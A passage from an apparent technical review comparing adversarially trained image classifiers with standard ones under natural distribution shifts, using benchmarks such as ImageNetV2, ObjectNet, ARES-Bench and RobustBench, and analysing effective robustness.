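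One test uses ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another image of the same class, and the other takes it from an image of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten L-infinity-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

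Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gave similar results. In 95% of its training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. Moayeri and colleagues fitted a new final layer to each network and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures. The gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all the L2-trained networks and for 60% of the L-infinity-trained ones. The linear model predicts this difference between the norms if backgrounds are not always the larger cue.

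These comparisons do not match the networks for ordinary accuracy. The L2-trained ResNet-50 with the largest budget gets 56.13% on ImageNet, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary one, and a less accurate network may rely on backgrounds regardless of why it is less accurate. The same problem is more serious in their test on ObjectNet. They divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, found a lower ratio for adversarially trained networks, and concluded that these networks are less robust even after allowing for their lower accuracy. But on a logit-linear trend like the one Taori and colleagues fit, any less accurate model has a lower ratio. On the invented line used earlier to compare models A and B, a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy keeps 86% of it under the shift, while one with 60% keeps 75%. A model can therefore have a lower ratio even when its effective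 robustness is zero.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious feature can protect a network from attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually red and the other five usually green, and trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. On test images that kept the tint, the networks trained with the strongest link between tint and class were the most accurate under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, far more than an attack limited to 4 or 8 steps can undo. The tint is a shortcut, like the background in the example of cows and camels. The result is hard to reconcile with the one-cause view, because relying on this shortcut made the networks harder to attack.

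### When L-infinity perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the conflict disappears. They model classification with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability ζ. Each feature is Gaussian, with mean μ or −μ depending on its class or background. Its separability is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of its noise, so a feature is easier to separate when its two clusters are far apart relative to their spread.

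Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure that fits a linear classifier to clean data, uses it to perturb the training data once, and fits a new classifier to the result. The test data are clean, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in only half of the examples. The perturbation has helped if the new classifier does better on these data than the first one.

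L2 perturbations produced no consistent gain. L-infinity perturbations helped over a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and otherwise did harm.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature has mean 1, the spurious one has mean 2, and both have noise of variance 1. A least-squares classifier weights a feature by its average agreement with the label, divided by its variance within a class. With ζ = 60%, the spurious feature's average agreement is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.01, the size Wang and colleagues used, reduces both averages by 0.01, which is 1% of the core feature's average but 2.5% of the spurious feature's, so weight moves to the core feature. With ζ = 95%, the spurious feature's average is 1.8 and falls by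 only 0.6%, so weight moves to the spurious feature.

An L2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature varies more within a class than the core feature does, so its weight is small relative to its average. The perturbation therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's average than of the core feature's, at both levels of bias. This would explain why L2 perturbations don't help.

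With noise of variance 1, a feature's separability is its squared size. The result for severe bias therefore agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that L-infinity training harms a model only when the spurious feature is the larger one. Wang and colleagues add that a weak enough correlation removes the harm even when the spurious feature is larger. All of their experiments used synthetic Gaussian data and linear classifiers, and the pattern was the same when they perturbed the data at every training step instead of once. They did not test photographs, where separability is hard to measure. Their perturbation budget was one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

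Adversarial training favours features that are large relative to the perturbation budget, and it harms robustness to natural shift when those features are less stable than the ones they replace.

### Why the kind of shift might matter

The example of cows and camels also shows how adversarial training can raise a model's accuracy under one shift and lower it under another. Suppose a sensor adds a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 to every feature. The texture classifier errs whenever the noise exceeds 0.1 in the wrong direction, which happens a quarter of the time, so it scores 75%. The background classifier still scores 95%. If adversarial training replaces the texture with the background, it raises accuracy under sensor noise by 20 points and lowers accuracy in the new country by 50.

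On this view, adversarial training should help only where a shift resembles small pixel changes. Moayeri and colleagues' results on two test sets fit this prediction. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage the object and the background alike, the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy was about the same for all their networks, while on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. However, Moayeri and colleagues left out ImageNet-C's weather category, and Ford and colleagues had found that an adversarially trained network did worse than an ordinary one on foggy images.

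The view is testable only if "resembles" is defined before the results are known. Otherwise, whenever adversarial training helps on a shift, the view's defenders can call that shift a small-pixel shift. Resemblance could be defined by distance in pixels, which makes neighbouring video frames the closest natural shift. It could also be defined by whether the shift mainly changes fine detail or broad structure, which a frequency analysis can measure. Moayeri and colleagues instead consider whether the shift breaks a correlation that the network has learned.

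These criteria can give different predictions. A black-and-white sketch is very far from a photograph in pixels, so the distance criterion gives no reason to expect a benefit. But sketching removes colour, texture and most of the background while keeping the outline. Adversarial training could therefore help with sketches if it makes a network rely less on faint texture and more on outlines, but it could hurt if it makes the network rely more on backgrounds instead.

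### Whether superposition is a separate cause

Since 2025, researchers have developed an explanation of adversarial examples based on superposition, which may give attacks a cause separate from that of failures under natural shift. A network stores features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

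Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 1,000 others. If an ordinary photograph fully activates three of these, they add at most 0.3 to the feature's reading, which the network can learn to subtract. An attacker who adds 0.01 of each of the 1,000, with the right signs, changes the reading by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, as much as if the feature itself were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer. Vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features stored, except for a dip where features form opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving overlaps between features about half as large as those in ordinary networks.

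In a real ResNet-18, nobody knows the true features or can control superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

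Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that interference between features can be enough on its own to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Their synthetic task has a known correct answer for every input, even after an attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had a third as many dimensions, PGD succeeded, and its perturbations matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more.

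Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last layer of image classifiers. When CIFAR-10 classifiers had only two dimensions to represent ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Overlap therefore explains only part of these networks' vulnerability, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples.

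They argue that an attack activates features in combinations that natural data never produce. If so, photographs from a new place would not trigger this failure, and fixing it would not make a model more robust to them.

However, the argument is weaker for shifted data than for ordinary data. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, features acquired directions with little interference between them only if they often occurred together in training. A cow on a beach combines features that rarely did, so some natural errors may come from interference. In the numerical example, though, one unexpected feature adds only 0.1 to the reading, a tenth of what the attacker achieves, so the effect is probably small unless the two features overlap strongly.

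Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, give a reason to think that the two kinds of robustness partly share a cause. They compared ordinary features from a ResNet-18 with features that each respond to a single concept, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same, but the single-concept features did better under random noise and real-world shifts. Less entangled features may therefore help with natural shift too. But Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, because rotating a set of non-overlapping directions can mix them across neurons. The gain may therefore come from the sparser features themselves rather than from reduced interference.

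Superposition could also put the two kinds of robustness in conflict. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) replicated Gorton and Lewis's result in small networks and found that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features. This leaves the network with fewer alternatives when its remaining features stop working in a new setting. Whether this matters for photographs depends on which features the network discards, since losing an unstable one would do no harm.

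### What the four views predict

The disputed cases include models that were not trained on adversarial examples. Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and they do unusually well under natural shift. Pretrained text classifiers learn from large amounts of general text before they are fine-tuned for a specific task.

Testing adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet can distinguish the one-cause view from the other three, but attacking image-text models tests the one-cause view more sharply. To tell "separate" from "conflict", researchers need to measure whether effective robustness is zero or negative, and whether it turns negative mainly where backgrounds change. Tests on noise, blur and neighbouring video frames best distinguish "separate" from "depends on the shift".

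| Disputed case | One cause | Separate | Conflict | Depends on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained image models on new photographs, such as ObjectNet | Positive effective robustness | Effective robustness near zero | Negative where backgrounds or other large cues change, especially after L2 training | Near zero or negative, since these shifts change large features |
| The same models on noise, blur and neighbouring video frames | Positive | Near zero | No particular loss, since the large cues stay in place | Positive, and largest where only fine detail changes |
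| Corruption-robust image models under attack | Clearly more robust than standard models | About as weak as standard models | No clear prediction, since corruptions leave background correlations intact | Some gain at small budgets after training on noise, little after training on fog |
| Image-text models under attack | Clearly more robust than standard models | Collapse at small budgets | Collapse, perhaps sooner than standard models if they use fewer large shortcuts | Collapse, since new places and styles do not resemble small pixel changes |
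| Pretrained text classifiers | Gains on new domains come with gains under attack | Gains on new domains, none under attack | Gains on new domains at some cost under attack | Gains under attack only where the attack changes wording as the new domain does |
| One model with both kinds of robustness | Common, since either kind brings the other | Possible, but each kind needs its own method | Difficult unless the model has large, stable features to use | Easiest for shifts that resemble small pixel changes |

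## Adversarially trained image models on new natural test sets

If the one-cause view is right, an adversarially trained network should lie above the line through the standard models. Taori and colleagues tested this in 2020 by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. This produced about a billion predictions, a hundred times as many as in earlier comparisons.

The testbed contains 78 standard networks, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet (a 2019 family), 86 networks with a method meant to add robustness, and 30 networks trained on much more data than the usual training set. These counts add up to 194, although the stated total is 204. The robustness methods include adversarial training, special data augmentation and changes to the architecture. Most of the networks came already trained from other research groups, so they differ in much more than the robustness method.

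The researchers used four PGD attacks, two with L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and two with L2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. To save computation, they attacked most models on only a tenth of the validation images. A model's attack score is its average accuracy under the four attacks. This measure is lenient: an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 21%, but its accuracy would be almost zero under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The score separates robust networks from ordinary ones well enough, but it isn't robust accuracy in the strict sense.

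### Where these networks fall relative to the line

The line fits the standard models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. The r² is 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

Adversarial training does not move networks off the ImageNetV2 line. The effective robustness of twelve adversarially trained networks in the testbed ranges from −0.45 to +1.35 points and averages about +0.2. Standard models lie up to about one point above or below the line, and a test set of 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a point. Only one of the twelve, a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8/255, falls outside the range of the standard models, and its ordinary accuracy is only 47.9%.

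The ResNet-50 trained with half that budget has an attack score of about 60%, almost three times that of an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only half a point. Adversarial training also lowered its ordinary accuracy by nearly 14 points, from 76.1% to 62.4%, so the ordinary network would be a much better choice for new photographs.

AdvProp, a milder use of adversarial examples, gave slightly better results. It trains a network on clean and adversarial images together but normalises the two kinds separately, so that the adversarial images act as extra training data. The testbed contains EfficientNets of several sizes trained with and without AdvProp. In the mid-sized ones, AdvProp raised the attack score from between 32% and 34% to about 50% and slightly raised ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points in the five larger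 pairs and fell by 0.2 and 0.4 points in two smaller ones. Both measures of robustness are therefore positive for the larger networks, as a useful method requires, but the gain is too small to be a reason to adopt AdvProp.

The YTBB-Robust anchor frames are a clearer exception. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one trained against L2 attacks and one against L-infinity attacks, each have an effective robustness of +6.4 points there. But in most cases adversarially trained networks score lower on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, because their baseline accuracy is lower. Simple data augmentation did better, with a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gaining 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness. The same network has an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2, so its gain on these frames does not carry over to new photographs in general. The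 line also fits YTBB-Robust worse than any other test set, so part of the 6.4 points may reflect the mismatch in classes.

### Does robustness to attack predict robustness to new data?

Taori and colleagues also measured how effective robustness to the attacks and effective robustness to image corruptions each correlated with effective robustness on the natural test sets, across all the non-standard models. They computed each model's effective robustness to the attacks using a line fitted to the standard models' attack scores, and did the same for corruptions using average accuracy on corrupted images.

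| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The strongest of the attack correlations, 0.36, accounts for only 13% of the variation between models. The choice of attack matters little. Taken separately, the four attacks have correlations between −0.05 and 0.01 on ImageNetV2 and between −0.23 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. There is no visible relationship on ImageNet-A either.

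The negative correlation for ObjectNet is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness conflict, because it covers every non-standard model, including those trained on extra data. Some of these, such as networks trained on a billion Instagram images, lie above the line on natural test sets but do no better than ordinary networks under attack. A few models like that can make the correlation negative even if adversarial training does no harm.

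The correlations with corruptions can mislead in the other direction. Of the individual corruptions, one version of brightening best predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images has an effective robustness of −0.28 on that test set. Networks that handle new photographs well also tend to handle brightened ones well, but training on brightened images doesn't make a network better at new photographs. The corruption correlations on video anchor frames are high enough to be interesting, but Taori and colleagues don't determine their cause.

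### More diverse data helps a little, and not always

Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that gave positive effective robustness on several natural test sets. On ImageNetV2 the effect was small:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Photographs in 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, several sizes | One billion Instagram images | About +1.5 |
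| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.2 |
| BiT-M, five sizes | ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes | −0.3 to −1.4 |

The extra data reduced the expected drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5 for EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model. The ResNet-152 has the largest effective robustness in the table, but it is about two points less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-152, which roughly cancels the gain. The ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M gained nothing from about 300 times as much data as usual. A different network trained on the same collection did gain, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The way the network uses the data may matter, or the quality and variety of the labels.

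Two further experiments by Taori and colleagues support this. In one, they trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images. In the other, they trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of the ImageNet classes and compared them on the 125 classes they shared. Accuracy changed a great deal in both, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not, so the networks moved along the line. More data of the same kind therefore makes a classifier more accurate without making it more robust, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues note that they couldn't test whether this changes with much larger sets, where ordinary accuracy is close to its limit.

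None of this extra data was adversarial, and the Instagram networks had attack scores of 24% to 30%, in the range of ordinary networks. The models in the testbed show little natural robustness, and most of it comes from models with no special resistance to attack. The image-text models that followed in 2021 made much greater gains under natural shift.

### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

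The testbed's networks come from many laboratories and differ in architecture, training time and augmentation, and these differences can hide an effect of adversarial training. ARES-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, allows a closer comparison. It covers 55 ImageNet models, including newer architectures such as Transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design choices taken from Transformers.

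Liu and colleagues adversarially trained twelve of these networks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. To reduce computation, they used only three PGD steps per training batch, each with a step size of two thirds of the budget. The other settings were similar to those of ordinary training. They also included adversarially trained networks from other groups, including three sizes of XCiT, another Transformer. They measured accuracy on ten test sets and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images per model.

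Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 66.1% on ImageNet, from 63.3% to 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet. Its relative robustness is therefore −10.3 points on ImageNetV2 and −8.8 on ObjectNet.

Liu and colleagues do not compute effective robustness, but their tables contain 24 networks trained in the ordinary way on the standard ImageNet training set, which is enough to fit a line. A least-squares fit on the logit scale gives

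ImageNetV2: logit β(x) = 0.917 · logit(x) − 0.498

ObjectNet: logit β(x) = 1.306 · logit(x) − 3.186,

with r² of 0.98 and 0.91. For an ordinary accuracy of 66.1%, the lines predict 52.8% on ImageNetV2 and 9.0% on ObjectNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 53.0% and 9.1%, so its effective robustness is +0.2 and +0.1 points. A cruder line through just two networks, VGG-13 and the large ConvNeXt, predicts 53.8% and 8.5%, which would make the two values −0.8 and +0.6. Either way, the network behaves on new photographs like any other network with 66% accuracy.

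We can check this without a fitted line by comparing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one that has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 scores 72.4% on ImageNet, 60.0% on ImageNetV2 and 13.0% on ObjectNet. VGG-19, an ordinarily trained network from 2014, scores 72.2%, 59.7% and 13.4%. The ResNet keeps 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, a level no ordinary network approaches, yet its accuracy on new photographs is nearly the same as VGG-19's.

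The newer architectures show the same pattern. In the table below, each arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with adversarial training, and ρ is the adversarially trained network's effective robustness relative to the lines fitted above.

| Architecture | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | ImageNetV2 | ρ | ObjectNet | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 34.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | +0.2 | 17.9 → 9.1 | +0.1 |
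| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 46.7 | 66.9 → 60.0 | +0.5 | 20.0 → 13.0 | +0.3 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 84.3 → 78.1 | 60.1 | 74.2 → 66.2 | +0.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | −0.2 |
| ViT, base | 75.8 → 73.4 | 49.7 | 61.6 → 60.4 | −0.2 | 13.2 → 12.7 | −0.8 |
| XCiT, large | 83.0 → 75.1 | 49.6 | 72.0 → 62.7 | +0.1 | 23.7 → 13.4 | −1.5 |
| Swin, base | 83.4 → 76.8 | 57.3 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 0.0 | 25.5 → 15.5 | −1.0 |

The most adversarially robust networks do not lie highest above the line, as they would if adversarial robustness brought even a little natural robustness with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 34.1% for ResNet-50 to 60.1% for the large ConvNeXt, while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stays within half a point of zero. Of the 19 adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, 18 have effective robustness between −0.2 and +0.6.

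The remaining network is a ResNet-152 with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features, and its effective robustness is −3.1. Taori and colleagues measured +0.4 for a network of the same type and almost the same ordinary accuracy. A gap this large probably comes from a difference in how the two laboratories prepared the images, so neither number is strong evidence of how robust this type of network is.

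### A possible loss on ObjectNet

The results on ObjectNet are less clear. The adversarially trained models' effective robustness ranges from −1.5 to +0.4 points and tends to be negative for the Transformers. But ordinary networks also vary widely, from 3.8 points below the ObjectNet line to 2.3 above it. The three ordinary networks furthest below the line are ViTs (the original image Transformer), which did badly when trained only on the standard ImageNet data.

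These three networks also lower the line. Without them, the line predicts 9.9% instead of 9.0% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and all 19 adversarially trained networks fall below it, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Removing them changes the ImageNetV2 results by less than a point. Some direct comparisons also suggest a small loss. The adversarially trained large ConvNeXt and an ordinary ResNet-152 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 78.1% and 78.2%, but score 17.7% and 20.0% on ObjectNet. But the adversarially trained small Swin has the same ImageNet accuracy as the ordinary base ViT, 75.8%, and scores higher on ObjectNet, 15.3% against 13.2%.

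The conflict view predicts a loss on ObjectNet, which has random backgrounds. A deficit of one or two points would fit that prediction, but a difference between architectures could also explain it, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The data do fairly clearly rule out the gain that the one-cause view predicts. Relative robustness falls by about 9 points for most architectures, almost entirely because ordinary accuracy falls.

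The benchmark's main finding, according to Liu and colleagues, is an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness for a given architecture. This is right in terms of raw accuracy, since adversarially training a ResNet or a Swin makes it a worse classifier for ObjectNet. But adversarial training lowers accuracy everywhere, on the original ImageNet images as much as on ImageNetV2. A training method that lost less accuracy on ordinary images should therefore lose correspondingly less on the new test sets. If the two kinds of robustness were inherently in conflict, the trade-off would remain even with such a method.

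Liu and colleagues name ViT as the exception because adversarial training raised its average accuracy over all ten test sets, from 35.8% to 39.1% for the base size. The gain comes from corrupted images and images in unusual styles, such as sketches and cartoons. Both sizes of ViT still lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, though less than the other networks did.

### ImageNet-A and difficult viewpoints

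On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of every architecture except ResNet-50, often steeply. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 14.1% for the large ConvNeXt and from 36.2% to 8.8% for the large XCiT. ResNet-50 improved from 0.1% to 2.6%, but the test set was built so that an ordinary ResNet-50 scores near zero, so almost any change to the model will help.

These numbers cannot be converted into effective robustness with a single linear fit. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below the bend score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while above it each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. If adversarial training lowers a network's ImageNet accuracy towards the bend, its ImageNet-A accuracy therefore falls a great deal, even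 if nothing else about the network has changed.

Comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The adversarially trained large ConvNeXt gets 14.1% on ImageNet-A, more than twice the 6.4% of the ordinary ResNet-152 with the same ImageNet accuracy. That may be because the images were selected for fooling a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-152 makes many of the same mistakes. Ordinary ViTs, which have a different design, score about 11% with an ImageNet accuracy of only 75% to 76%, and the adversarially trained large XCiT scores 8.8% at about the same accuracy. ImageNet-A gives no clear sign that adversarial training helps, but it depends too much on one architecture's mistakes to show that it harms.

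Liu and colleagues also used ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images of three-dimensional objects from viewpoints that a search method found hard for classifiers. It tests a change that no small pixel budget covers, though it is not strictly a natural shift, since the search chose the viewpoints. Adversarial training evidently gives no protection against these viewpoints. The adversarially trained large ConvNeXt scores 12.8%, against 14.8% for the equally accurate ordinary ResNet-152, and the adversarially trained small Swin scores 10.8%, against 13.3% for the equally accurate ordinary ViT.

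Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, and that shape-based features don't necessarily work for a new viewpoint or an uncommon object. To test the first part, they filtered out all but the coarse structure of each image, then gradually restored finer detail until the network classified the image correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less detail than ordinary ones. This agrees with the non-robust features account, since the networks did stop relying on patterns too fine for a person to see. But giving up those patterns didn't help with new photographs. On ImageNetV2, the fine patterns were apparently about as reliable as the coarse ones that replaced them.

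### Extra data in ARES-Bench

The same tables can be used to check the earlier finding about more diverse data. Nine networks in ARES-Bench were pre-trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K before Liu and colleagues tested them on the usual 1,000 classes. Their raw gains are large. The biggest ViT's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 76.0% on ImageNetV2 and from 11.2% to 30.5% on ObjectNet. Liu and colleagues conclude that pre-training significantly improves natural robustness.

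But its ordinary accuracy also rose, from 75.2% to 85.8%, and at that accuracy the lines fitted above predict 76.0% and 30.2%. Its effective robustness is therefore about zero. For the nine pre-trained networks, effective robustness lies between −0.4 and +0.9 on ImageNetV2 and between −1.5 and +2.9 on ObjectNet. Pre-training moves a network along nearly the same line as adversarial training, but in the opposite direction. It is by far the better choice for new photographs, but only because it produces a better classifier in general.

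### Why the RobustBench correlation points the other way

The analysis by Croce and colleagues that accompanies RobustBench seems to contradict all this. Among the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher ordinary accuracy on three shifted test sets. These were CIFAR-10.1, which was newly collected; CINIC-10, which includes images from a different source; and CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

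The likely reason is that robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy rise together among these models, as Croce and colleagues point out. Nearly all of them are adversarially trained, and the later ones use larger networks, more data and better training recipes, which improve accuracy of every kind. ARES-Bench shows that such a correlation can be strong without any transfer, since its networks all lie on the line of the standard models. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 to the large ConvNeXt, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 34.1% to 46.7% to 60.1%, and accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises from 53.0% to 60.0% to 66.2%.

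Croce and colleagues did not compute effective robustness, so their data cannot show whether the CIFAR-10 models lie above such a line. They say their conclusions agree qualitatively with those of Taori and colleagues. Even a clear result on CIFAR-10 might not apply to ImageNet.

They also tested whether resistance to attack carries over to naturally shifted images by running AutoAttack on the shifted sets within the same budget as before. The models that were most robust on CIFAR-10 were also the most robust on its variants, so resistance to small perturbations tends to extend to somewhat unfamiliar images. These models still misclassify many of the shifted images even without an attack.

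### A larger comparison from 2025

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration, size and three kinds of robustness. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they compared adversarially trained networks with standard versions of the same networks. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to data from other domains but significantly lowers ordinary accuracy and makes it less even across classes. This appears to contradict the two earlier benchmarks.

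The difference comes largely from the test sets. Hesse and colleagues measure robustness to other domains with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets that show objects as stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes. All five remove or replace the object's texture but leave its outline recognisable. None contains ordinary photographs taken in a new way, as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet do. These shifts are about the most favourable one could choose for networks that have learned to rely less on fine texture. Taori and colleagues had already found gains on ImageNet-R for some adversarially trained networks.

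Hesse and colleagues also use a different score. They divide a network's accuracy on each of the five sets by its ImageNet accuracy and take the geometric mean of the ratios. These ratios disadvantage less accurate networks, so the gain on the five sets is probably real. But the same score gives the opposite result on new photographs. Calculated from the ARES-Bench figures for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, it falls with adversarial training from 0.44 to 0.33 for ResNet-50 and from 0.53 to 0.44 for the large ConvNeXt.

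Hesse and colleagues also found that training networks on ImageNet-21K instead of the usual 1,000 classes improved almost every quality they measured. The larger training set made Transformers more accurate and more resistant to image corruption, but less robust to attacks limited to small changes. The researchers measured robustness to attack with a one-step attack and PGD, dividing the results by ordinary accuracy, and a check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

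## Shifts on which adversarial training does help

An adversarially trained network scores about as well on new photographs as other networks with the same ordinary accuracy, but it does better than them on some other shifts. Adversarial training makes a network steadier across video frames, better at recognising paintings and sketches, and less sensitive to noise and blur. It also lowers ordinary accuracy, so a network can have positive effective robustness (ρ) on one of these shifts and still score lower on it than before the training.

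### Neighbouring video frames

In the worst-frame test on the two video sets, Taori and colleagues measured ρ relative to standard networks with the same accuracy on the anchor frames. The adversarially trained networks averaged a ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The correlation between ρ and effective robustness to the PGD attacks was 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust, compared with about zero on ImageNetV2.

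Relative robustness (τ) is less favourable. Among the variants of ResNet-50, which share one baseline, adversarial training gives an average ρ of +4.3 and +3.9 points on the two sets but an average τ of −8.5 and −0.7. The definitions of the two measures connect these numbers. If f is the original network and f′ the retrained one, then

ρ(f′) − τ(f′) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f′)).

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust the difference is 12.8 points, so a standard network that only matched the adversarially trained ones on the anchor frames would score that much below the original ResNet-50. The adversarially trained networks' extra steadiness recovers 4.3 of those points, which leaves them 8.5 points below the ResNet-50. On YTBB-Robust, the extra steadiness recovers 3.9 of 4.6 points.

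Someone who wants correct labels throughout a clip is therefore better off with the ordinary ResNet-50 if their videos resemble the first set. On the second set the choice makes little difference on average, and some adversarially trained variants do better. The positive ρ matters mainly to someone who needs resistance to attack anyway, because it means the network will lose less on video than its lower accuracy suggests. A network can also be steady without adversarial training. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was trained on extra data, has a ρ of +2.4 and +7.4 on the two sets and is far more accurate.

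### Paintings, sketches and stylised images

Some adversarially trained networks gain on both ρ and τ on ImageNet-R. The clearest case in Taori and colleagues' testbed is a PGD-trained network with feature-denoising layers. Its ρ is +22.7 points and its τ is +5.7 points, so it classifies more renditions correctly than the network it was derived from, although it is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Related networks from the same laboratory also gain on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

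The denoising layers could be responsible for some of this, but the testbed also includes an adversarially trained "baseline" from that laboratory, apparently without the layers, which seems to belong to the same cluster of high scorers. ARES-Bench provides a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-50 both normally and adversarially. Adversarial training raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 40.3% on ImageNet-R and from 7.4% to 13.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, which uses style transfer to repaint ImageNet photographs with the textures of other pictures. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by almost 10 points.

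These gains count as effective robustness even without a fitted line. Expected accuracy under a shift falls when ordinary accuracy falls, so ρ must have risen by more than τ, which is 4.9 points on ImageNet-R and 5.8 points on the stylised images.

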